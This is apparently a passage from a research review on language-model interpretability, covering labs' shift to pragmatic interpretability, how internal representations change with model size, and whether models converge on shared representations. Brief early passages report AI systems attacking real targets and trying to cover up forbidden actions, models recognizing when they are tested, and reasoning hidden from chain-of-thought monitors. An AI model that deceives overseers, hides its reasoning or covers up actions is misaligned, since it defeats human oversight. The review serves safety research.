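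Neither commenter measures the risk, which probably differs between kinds of findings. A detector for deception that doesn't appear in a model's written output does little to make the model more capable. An explanation of why some internal states lead to better reasoning could suggest how to train for them, and a company with its own interpretability researchers can use that explanation without publishing it. The objection is therefore a reason to be careful about which topics to study and what to publish. It would justify abandoning the study only if the expected harm from faster progress exceeded the benefit of catching problems that other methods miss.

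### How laboratories have changed their priorities

Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks once aimed to take a network apart and explain all of its behaviour from the parts. Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal, for overlapping reasons.

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's new approach, which they named pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that suit its skills and that it considers critical to making advanced AI go well. It measures progress with proxy tasks, whose checkable results stand in for the real goal. One example is making a model less likely to recognize when it is being tested. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail.

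The team's reason came partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of active features. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations. Accuracy improved, but the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For instance, it expected classifiers built on these features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

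Nanda and colleagues say near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. They don't rule out that it could work with more time and investment, and they don't ask others to stop trying. They also accept curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers limit the time they spend on it and eventually test the results on a proxy task.

Anthropic's change came a year later. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms, but over the past year had turned towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

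As more of a model's thinking happens internally, methods that read only its text may catch fewer problems. Lindsey gives this as one reason why it is more urgent to improve tools that inspect activations. Incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real targets, or tried to cover up forbidden actions, have also created demand for investigations into what a model was representing when it acted.

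OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson from Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the findings underscore the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Its system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation and warns that similar declines in future generations would soon leave the company with much less confidence in its current monitors. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI also discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability company, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

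Some researchers think the pragmatic turn gives up too much. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that important discoveries often come from a drive to find deep truths, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. This commenter thinks planning around results within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A third, who has doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, says the retreat from its larger goals was entirely foreseeable.

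*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes how the pragmatic approach selects research. That approach compares interpretability methods, which take extra effort, with simpler methods that don't look inside the model. Research then continues only on the methods that beat the simpler ones, even if other methods taught researchers more about the model. This matters for models that keep growing, because a tool can perform well on today's model without anyone knowing why it works or when it will stop working.

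The pragmatic teams can reply that researchers also need some way to tell when they have understood a model, and that the work on sparse autoencoders went on for months without one. A prediction about a larger model would be a demanding test of both approaches. Researchers who understood how a state space is organised should be able to predict which of their tools will work on the next model.

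## What changes in the space as models get larger?

Researchers have compared the state spaces of small and large models using many measures. As models grow, some measures change steadily, some jump and then level off, and some barely change. Most of the studies include only models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, far below the largest current models, and few separate the effect of size from the effects of training.

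### A split between narrow and wide models

The readout subspace consists of the directions that the unembedding uses to score the next token. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (2026), Xu asks whether distances between states line up with that subspace. For example, a model should predict "France" after both "Paris is the capital of" and "Lyon is a city in". If the distances between states at a layer reflect upcoming predictions, the states for these two texts should be close together, and the state for a text that leads to "seven" should be farther away.

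Xu's measure, Subspace PGA, checks whether a layer's pattern of distances matches the readout subspace better than it matches random subspaces of the same size. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the readout subspace's score and the average score for random subspaces. If random subspaces averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a readout subspace score of 0.50 would give a z-score of 10.

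Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The peak z-scores were between 9 and 24, so chance can't explain the match. But a model with a higher z-score doesn't necessarily have a closer match, because random subspaces of a wider space tend to differ less from one another, which can itself raise the z-score.

The models differed more during training. Those with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost the match in their late layers, even as their predictions improved, while those with a width of 2,048 or more kept it throughout. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that had moved away from the readout subspace, and removing them restored the match. The smaller models had therefore kept an arrangement suited to prediction, but a distance-based measure did not detect it because variation in other directions was larger.

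Greater depth can't explain why Pythia-410m lost the match while Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b kept it. Pythia-410m has 24 layers, the same number as Pythia-1.4b and more than Pythia-1b, which has 16. Width or total parameter count could explain the difference, since both are larger in the two models that kept the match. The series has no model with a width between 1,024 and 2,048, so we can't tell whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

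In November 2026, Xu replaced the preprint with a largely new paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, whose abstract contains no claim about model size. The new paper gives a reason to be careful with distances between states. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may assign "cup" and "glass" about equal probability. A tiny change in the state can then switch which word is more likely, while a much larger change might affect only implausible words.

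Xu tested this by changing final states along the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. The pattern held in all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Two states can therefore be close together and still lead to different predictions.

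### Jumps and plateaus

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports the sharpest jump, in a study of concepts. The researchers recorded the states of ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 26,074 exam questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the 12-billion-parameter model, allowing only one feature to be active for each question. A language model gave the features labels such as "Newton's Laws Applications", and the researchers kept the labels that best predicted when a feature was active. They then rotated each smaller model's states to fit the largest model's as closely as possible and counted how many of the concepts became active.

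Fewer than 5 per cent of the concepts were active in models with up to 160 million parameters. The share was about 95 per cent at 410 million and stayed above 98 per cent from 2.8 billion upwards. It jumped at the same model size for most subjects, although business concepts stabilised only above 1 billion parameters.

The features all came from the largest model, so the test shows when a smaller model's states can be rotated into the larger model's arrangement, which may not be when the smaller model first represents a concept. The test is also limited to one feature per question. If one strong direction dominates all of a small model's states, the same few features will be chosen for almost every question and the rest will seem to be missing. Xu's finding that dominant directions can hide other structure makes this explanation plausible. But the two splits between small and large models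 fall at different sizes. Pythia-410m is on the small side of Xu's split and the large side of this one.

The plateau after 410 million parameters may also be an artifact of the measure. Once 98 per cent of a fixed list of broad concepts are active, the count has almost no room to rise, and it leaves out finer concepts that only a larger model has. The space could therefore still be changing as models grow, even though the curve is flat.

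Some thresholds appear only because an effect is hard to detect in small models. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) relates the curvature of a model's representations to how well they predict human brain activity. Within stages of training, this link was statistically detectable only in larger models such as Pythia-1b. The paper attributes this to a better signal-to-noise ratio, so the same link could exist in smaller models but be too faint to measure.

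*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using more than 25,000 chains of thought, and reports sharp changes in some subjects and none in others. Anderson recorded the final-layer state after each token, then counted the independent directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation.

| Subject | Directions, 8B model | Directions, 70B model |
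|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

The states for computer code separated into clearer clusters. Their clustering score rose from 0.13 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Anderson calls these changes phase transitions, but measurements at two sizes can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The models also come from different releases, so differences in training may explain part of the result. The repeated figure of 501 may be a ceiling set by the analysis, such as the number of samples or components it could use. In that case, the dimension for mathematics could have changed a lot while the measured value stayed at 501.

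### Trends that continue with size

The influence of context changes more steadily as models grow. Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), compares Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Conklin estimated the entropy of the states, a measure of how widely they spread, and then the entropy remaining among states that shared the same token, the same pair of neighbouring tokens, or the same run of three.

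Suppose the total entropy is 10 bits. Knowing the token leaves 6 bits, knowing the pair leaves 4, and knowing the run of three leaves 3. Single tokens then account for 40 per cent of the entropy, pairs for a further 20 per cent and runs of three for another 10 per cent, leaving 30 per cent unexplained. In the Pythia models, the share for single tokens fell with size, and the shares for pairs and runs of three rose. So a larger model's state at "bank" would depend less on the word itself and more on whether the text says "river bank" or "bank loan".

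The unexplained share also grew with size. It could reflect abstract properties, such as a text's topic or tone, or it could be noise. Labels based on two or three neighbouring words can't distinguish the two. To compare models of different widths, Conklin divided each state into pieces of 32 numbers, which ignores some of the relationships between pieces. The trend is fairly good evidence that larger models use more local context, but it reveals little about what else they represent.

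*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports that "semantic distance" falls as models grow. This measure compares the meanings of the words that a model and a group of people would use to continue the same text, rather than two states inside a model. Across six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the mean squared distance fell from about 0.34 to 0.30.

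Picozzi repeated the comparison with 64,000 human responses at 640 points in five stories. The distance again fell, by 0.00872 for each unit increase in the logarithm of parameter count (95 per cent interval 0.00556 to 0.01202). If this is the natural logarithm, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by about 0.02. The trend is small but appears in both sets of human responses. Some difference in the internal states must account for it, but this measure can't show what that difference is.

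A more direct test of abstraction uses a game with a hidden rule. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave models four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "zir". The model had to answer "left" or "right" to each word and then saw whether its answer earned a reward. From time to time, all four correct answers reversed without warning. A model that only memorises answers has to relearn the answer for each word, but one that infers the reversal can change all four after a single mistake.

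Zeng and Wang tested eleven Llama and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models inferred the reversal in a greater share of sessions, with a correlation of 0.83 between that share and the logarithm of size. The researchers then used three scores to study how the models represented the rule currently in force:

- Decoding accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can identify the current rule from the states.
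- Cross-condition generalisation measures whether a classifier trained under some conditions also works under others.
- Parallelism measures whether the step from one rule to the other points in the same direction under different conditions.

Only decoding accuracy rose significantly with size, although the other two scores tended upwards. The current rule was thus easier to decode from larger models, but the evidence that they represented it in a more general form is weaker. With eleven models from two families, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. For the model's own left-or-right response, however, decoding accuracy rose with size while the directions became less consistent, so reporting only one score could make the space seem either more or less orderly.

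### Properties that size barely changes

Size had little effect on how closely the distances between states resemble distances in a hierarchy. In a family tree, the distance between two people can be the number of parent–child links separating them. Any four people can form two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the pairs gives three totals. In a tree, the two largest totals are always equal. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how far sets of four token states depart from this rule, using the formula

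δ = ½ × (largest total − second-largest total).

They divided the result by the largest distance between any two states in the set. A value of zero means a perfect fit to a tree.

The atlas contains 818,904 measurements from ten models, but its comparison of sizes covers only Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the final layer, the larger model's median was 0.029 lower than the smaller one's for the base version and 0.035 higher for the version specialised in mathematics. Models of similar size differed much more, with medians from 0.429 to 0.633 among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Layers within a model differed even more. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the final layer's median was 0.32 to 0.45 lower than the middle layers', depending on the type of prompt.

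Yang and colleagues report medians from 0.31 to nearly 1, but the formula can't give values that high with the ordinary Euclidean distances they used. The limit for any four points is 0.29, which the corners of a square reach. If the sides have length 1, the totals are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41, and dividing by the diagonal gives 0.29. A common variant of the measure doubles the result, but that raises the limit only to 0.59. The atlas must therefore record something other than its stated quantity, which makes its small size effect hard to interpret.

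*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measures the angle between the direction that favours the chosen token and the directions along which states vary most. On open-ended prompts, all ten models had angles between 85.4 and 87.8 degrees. On a more varied set of prompts, the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, had the lowest angle, at 82.3 degrees. Most pairs of directions in a wide space are nearly at right angles anyway, so this measure has little room to vary with model size.

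Picozzi ranked directions in the space by how much a small change along each one affects the predicted probabilities. The effect falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the 40th direction has about half the effect of the 20th. This held for models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and across model families. A larger model may represent more, but a few directions still influence the next token far more than the rest.

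Anderson also reports that the step from one token's state to the next tends to reverse part of the previous step, with an average cosine of about −0.4 in every subject and at both sizes. Anderson attributes this to the architecture. But a sequence of unrelated points would give about −0.5, because consecutive steps share a point. If that point has an unusually high coordinate, the step towards it is positive in that coordinate and the step away is negative. The constant cosine may therefore show only that states at neighbouring tokens differ a great deal.

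### Why size is hard to isolate

Developers usually make a model wider and deeper at the same time, so comparing ordinary model sizes can't separate the effects of width and depth. Conklin varied each one separately in two sets of BERT models, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. One set had 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768, and the other had a width of 768 and 2 to 12 layers.

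Increasing either width or depth raised the share of entropy due to context, but width had a much stronger effect. Width also made the representations of different word pairs and three-word sequences easier to separate, while depth had no clear effect on this. Depth did more than width to increase the unexplained share of entropy. These models are small and work differently from current chatbots, so the relative effects of width and depth could change at larger sizes.

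Training length causes a subtler problem. A space can change during training much as it changes with size, so a small model that has finished training can look like a large one that hasn't. Conklin followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training and found that its states came to reflect individual tokens early on, then context over a long later period. Sawmya and colleagues also saw changes during training that resembled those with size, in the 12-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 3 per cent of their concepts were active during its first 1,000 training steps, and more than 99 per cent were active at the end.

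Effective dimension both rises and falls during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked it in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. In both families, the dimension first dropped sharply, then rose, and later fell again. If two models reach these phases at different times, which one has the higher dimension can depend on when they are compared.

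Giving every model the same data, as Pythia does, doesn't solve this. Three hundred billion tokens is about 4,300 per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model but only 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Pythia-6.9b would need about 5 trillion tokens to receive as many per parameter as Pythia-410m. That ratio may not be the right way to equate their training, but Xu's narrow models lost their match gradually during training, so the wider ones might lose theirs too if trained for long enough.

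The data and training settings also matter. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions are in use, depends strongly on batch size (the amount of text used for each update) and weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero). It concludes that existing measures of geometry mainly reflect training choices and can't reliably predict performance. Models of different sizes from different companies usually differ in these choices and in their data.

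Zeng and Wang showed that training can change a model's state space without changing the model's size. They trained their models further on sequences from the hidden-rule game. Decoding accuracy for the current rule rose from 0.750 to 0.869, and parallelism rose from 0.481 to 0.638. The share of sessions in which the models inferred a reversal rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent. A difference between a small model and a large one could therefore come from exposure to similar tasks in training rather than from size.

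Even in a perfectly controlled model series, distances between hidden states would be hard to compare across models. Picozzi points out that stretching the coordinates of a hidden layer, like rotating them, need not change a model's predictions. Stretching, unlike rotation, changes distances. If one coordinate becomes ten times as large and the parameters that multiply it become a tenth as large, the output stays the same, but states that differ in that coordinate are much farther apart, and the principal directions of variation may change too. Distances can still be informative because training favours some coordinate systems over others. A trend in distance or effective dimension is more convincing if a causal test or a measure based on predictions also shows it.

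### Does the structure change predictably?

A language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation, often following a simple curve closely enough that they can forecast it. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) hypothesises that the amount and kind of structure inside trained networks also change predictably with scale, and that these changes produce the improvements in behaviour.

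Farrugia-Roberts tested part of this idea on transformers with only about 142,000 parameters. The transformers had to predict sequences of the letters A, B and C from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far. These probabilities form a known geometric pattern, and a linear probe can approximately recover it from the network's final layer. Researchers can therefore measure how far the internal structure is from an exact target, which they can't do for most concepts in a large language model.

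Sixteen networks trained for 10 million steps each. Their prediction error and the probe's error both fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in training divided the error by about the same factor. In one longer run of 100 million steps, the probe's error reached a minimum, rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching an arrangement close to the ideal but not identical to it. If g is the remaining gap between the current arrangement and the one the network approaches, and c is the fixed gap between that arrangement and the ideal, the squared error is

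|g + c|² = |g|² + 2g·c + |c|².

Early in training, |g|² is much larger than the other terms, so the error follows a power law if |g|² does. As g shrinks to zero, the error levels off at |c|². If g and c point in partly opposite directions, the middle term is negative and can produce the dip. A simple version of this model didn't fit the measurements, but the model shows how a smooth process can produce a curve that seems to change course.

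The experiment varied training steps but kept the number of parameters constant, so it doesn't yet support the hypothesis for larger models. The two errors also fell together, which doesn't show that better internal structure caused better predictions. Farrugia-Roberts lists both questions as future work.

Picozzi comes closer to a forecast, but of outputs, not internal states. Picozzi fitted a relation between prediction error and agreement with human word choices using only Pythia models. This relation predicted the agreement of OLMo checkpoints and five other models with a correlation of 0.76, even though the model families differed in much more than size.

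The hypothesis would be in doubt if curves fitted to smaller models repeatedly failed to predict the next size up, even when developers had kept the data and training settings the same. It would also be in doubt if two models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, differed as much as two models where one is ten times the size of the other, or if a trend disappeared when researchers measured the same property in another reasonable way. A sudden jump wouldn't refute the hypothesis if researchers could predict where it would occur. The existing thresholds already give some reason for doubt, since one measure places Pythia-410m with the small models and another places it with the large ones. But this disagreement would count as a failed prediction only if the hypothesis had specified which measure should change, and at what size.

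## Do larger models arrive at the same internal space?

Only the developer of a closed model can record its activations. Outsiders who want to know how Claude or GPT-6 works have to study open models, which usually come from other companies and are often much smaller. If language models all come to organise their state spaces in the same way as they grow, findings about an open model should largely hold for a closed one. Developers could also do much of their research on a small model and apply it to a large one. If the spaces become less alike as models grow, researchers will have to study each new model separately.

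### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, images and text are both shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will recover the same relations between things.

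"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models to converge on similar representations. First, fewer representations of the world work for many tasks than for a few. Second, training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. The third reason, the capacity hypothesis, bears most directly on size. If a best representation exists, large networks can all get close to it, while small ones may settle on different approximations.

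To test the idea, Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models. They measured what fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable, but it reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. This is still well above the 0.01 expected by chance with about 1,000 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

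### How CKA compares two spaces

Researchers can't compare two models coordinate by coordinate, because the widths may differ and the axes of the residual stream have no special status. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), instead compares the relations between items within each model. A researcher records both models' states for the same items and subtracts each model's average state. The next step is to make a table for each model with the dot product of every pair of items. If K and L are the two tables,

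CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Suppose a model with two coordinates puts "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and "car" at (−1, −1). These points average to zero, so they don't need centering. The dot products of the words with themselves are 1, 1 and 2. The dot product is 0 for cat and dog, and −1 for each of the other two pairs. A second model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with "cat" at (0, 1), "dog" at (−1, 0) and "car" at (1, −1). Every word has new coordinates, but all the dot products are the same. With each pair counted in both orders, the numerator of CKA is 10 and the denominator is √(10 × 10), so CKA is 1.

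Doubling every coordinate of the second model would also leave the score at 1, but stretching only one coordinate would lower it. For example, tripling the first model's horizontal coordinate would give a CKA of 0.85 between the stretched and original versions.

### Why large models can look more alike than they are

If the second model in the example swapped the positions of "dog" and "car", CKA would still be 0.7, even though the two models would now group different words together. The score is high because three items in two dimensions can't differ very much. The same problem affects real models when there are few items and many coordinates. For two models whose states are independent random numbers, CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, that gives 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. Real states use fewer effective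 dimensions, so the inflation is smaller, but wider models still tend to score higher even when their states are no more alike.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify this problem and a similar one with depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model many times, measured the scores that arose by chance, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded them.

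Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA did not rise systematically as models grew. The correlation between shared nearest neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

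### Agreement on common words

Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared language models with each other in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They avoided both problems by using a corrected CKA that averages zero for unrelated models, and by comparing layers at fixed relative depths instead of searching for the best match. They also compared directions found by a method called the Jacobian lens, rather than ordinary activations. For each word and layer, the lens finds the direction that, on average, most increases a model's tendency to say that word now or later. Together these directions make up the model's J-space.

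The study covers 23 base models (models without chat training) from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. The models range from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow compared 1,456 words across all 207 pairs of models from different families.

| Compared between models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Word directions in the first block | 0.50 |
| Word directions in late layers | 0.78 |
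| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Late layers with shuffled words | 0.002 |

Different models' output vectors, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix, match fairly well, and the residual stream carries their structure back through every layer, even an untrained one. When Murphy and Brostow reset the blocks of ten models to random values but kept the trained output vectors, late-layer CKA fell from 0.78 to 0.57, so the trained blocks account for about 0.21 of the original score. Removing word co-occurrence patterns left a score of 0.72, so shared word statistics explain little of the agreement.

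Late-layer CKA rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.022 to 0.087. Most of the rise came below 1 billion parameters, and the score then levelled off. The plateau may partly reflect the choice of measure, because the overlap between words' ten nearest neighbours rose by 0.068 per tenfold increase, and did so within every family. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that neighbourhoods keep converging even when the overall layout doesn't.

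Size is also not the main difference between these models. Gemma-3 models scored only 0.66 to 0.71 at every size, which is below the average by at least as much as a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score. Training data probably matters too. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) finds that CKA between single-language models rose steadily as their training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

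### One rotation between two models

Two spaces can have the same shape even if their corresponding directions affect model output differently, so Murphy and Brostow also ran a causal test. For each of 56 pairings of a source model with a receiving model from another family, they used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from the source's word directions to the receiver's. They then rotated the source's directions for 300 other words and added them to the receiver's activations. In late layers, the intended word became the receiver's top prediction in 96.9 to 99.5 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the models.

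A stricter test is whether a rotated direction has the same side effects as the receiver's own direction for the same word. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow compared the two directions' effects on the probabilities of 2,499 other words. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72. The best linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, achieved 0.78, so the rotation recovered 92 per cent of that. In middle layers the figures were 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the linear map. A rotation fitted to shuffled words produced no correlation.

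A rotation does surprisingly well, given that, as Picozzi pointed out, stretching a hidden layer's coordinates need not change a model's predictions, so the angles in each model could have been arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow prove that the rescaling steps in most current transformers rule this out for the residual stream. Each block rescales a vector to a fixed length before using it, and after that step, later parameters can undo a rotation but not a stretch. The proof shows that angles within one model are meaningful, but it doesn't explain why two models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis explains the similarity.

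The 92 per cent is a share of what a linear map can carry over between models, and a linear map does not carry over everything. When Murphy and Brostow steered two models from different families towards the same word, each with its own direction, the side effects in the two models had a correlation of only about 0.45. A rotated direction thus has roughly the same effect as the receiving model's own direction, but the receiving model's associations with the word can differ considerably from the source model's.

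The effect also extends, more weakly, to networks that have never processed text. Murphy and Brostow rotated directions from language models into 19 image classifiers trained only on pictures and numbered categories. The rotated directions shifted the classifiers toward the intended category, 23 per cent as strongly as the classifiers' own directions did.

### Broad layout and close neighbours

Two models might both separate sentences about football from sentences about cooking, but place different pairs of football sentences closest together. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested for this with 10,000 web sentences. They ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the two rankings. Over all pairs, the correlation was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs in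 which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in either model, and was 0.31 with 2,000 neighbours.

Part of the fall is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the items compared differ less. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and half were older models that read text in both directions and don't generate it. Local agreement can increase with size and still be low, so this is consistent with the rising neighbourhood overlap in the other studies. But the result means that a high overall score is weak evidence that two models draw the same fine distinctions.

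Wu and Khosla also tested what the broad agreement depends on by giving one model a sentence and the other an altered version. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely changed the agreement, so agreement on these sentences depends largely on their words and not on who did what. Alterations like changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Even lists of made-up words, which have no meaning to share, gave a correlation of 0.31.

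### Similar states, different reasoning

Comparing models' states while they solve problems is a harder test of similarity than comparing their states for single words. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, recorded the states of 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

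Murphy and Brostow found the opposite trend, with agreement rising towards the late layers, but they compared directions for words, averaged over many texts. Usama and Chang compared the states that models reach on particular problems. Two models can have matching directions for "yes" and "no" and still give different answers, or reach the same answer through different states.

The drop to 0.274 is the most convincing of Usama and Chang's results, because the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe could have hidden this drop but not caused it. The drop isn't direct evidence about reasoning, though, since late layers also prepare the wording of an answer.

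Usama and Chang also report that models were more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830). But each group contained only about 200 problems, and with so few, even random states with a width of 2,048 would score about 0.91. Nearest-neighbour overlap, a measure that width affects far less, shows the same pattern. Mathematics is an exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters hardly changed the overall gap between hard and easy problems.

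Untrained networks scored higher on similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and the neighbour measure again showed the same pattern. Much of the similarity between models must therefore come from their shared design. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar. In Murphy and Brostow's study, however, the trained blocks brought word directions closer together, so training may make models more alike in some respects and less alike in others.

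The evidence that models don't use the information they share is weaker. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly did so for another model with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers, depending on the test. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared information has little causal role. But a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right may only track how hard the question is, and there is no reason to expect that removing it would change the answer.

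Usama and Chang expect findings about how models take in text to carry over from one model to another, but not findings about late-layer reasoning. If they are right, an open model is a poor substitute for a closed one on the questions that matter most for safety, such as why a model chose a harmful action.

### Carrying a direction from a small model to a large one

Models in one family share a tokenizer and much of their training, which makes it easier to transfer a direction from one size to another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes moving directions from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. These directions control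 which language the model responds in. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes the same approach as a general way to steer large models with small ones.

*VERS* (2026) covers a much larger gap in model size. It describes a direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that shortens reasoning and reduces expressions of doubt. When mapped into larger models, the direction had both effects at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, almost 140 times the original.

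Reading the larger models through the small model's space was less successful. *VERS* trained a pair of networks to describe the small model's states in text and rebuild them, then mapped states from models with 8 and 30 billion parameters into the small model's space and ran the same networks on them. The method worked only partly, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. A steering direction can work in a larger model as long as that model retains what the direction relies on in the small one, but reading the larger model's states fully would require a map that also preserves whatever is new.

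*VERS* fitted its maps by running the same text through both models and recording both sets of activations. Murphy and Brostow's rotations also require access to both models' internals. An outsider can learn from an open model that a certain kind of direction exists, but can't use these methods to find it in a closed one. Direct transfer therefore mainly helps the companies that own the large models.

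A linear map from a smaller space to a larger one also can't cover all of the larger space. If the small model has 2,000 coordinates and the large one has 8,000, the mapped directions span at most 2,000 of the large model's dimensions. However well the map fits, it can't produce a direction at right angles to all of those.

### Concepts that only the largest models have

Murphy and Brostow's 1,456 words are all among the 40,000 most frequent in English, and each is a single token in all five families' vocabularies. Nearly two thirds are nouns. A model with 1 billion parameters has had ample opportunity to learn words like "elephant". A larger model could add a million concepts that the small one lacks without changing the CKA for these words. The plateau above 1 billion parameters is therefore evidence about common vocabulary, but almost no evidence about what else a model with trillions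 of parameters has learned.

Testing rarer concepts in the same way would be difficult. A small model produces some state for any text, even an advanced proof that it can't follow. If its states for a set of proofs didn't match a large model's, the mismatch could mean that the small model organises the ideas differently or that it doesn't represent them at all. Huh and colleagues suggest a limit of this kind, in which the similarity between two models is limited by the information in their inputs and by each model's capacity.

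If the capacity hypothesis is right that large networks approach the same solution and small ones miss it in different ways, outsiders who want a substitute for a closed model should study the most capable open model available, such as Kimi K3, rather than a smaller one that is easier to run. But these comparisons do not show that models as large as Kimi K3 converge, because the largest model in them has 235 billion parameters and the largest compared across families has 72 billion.

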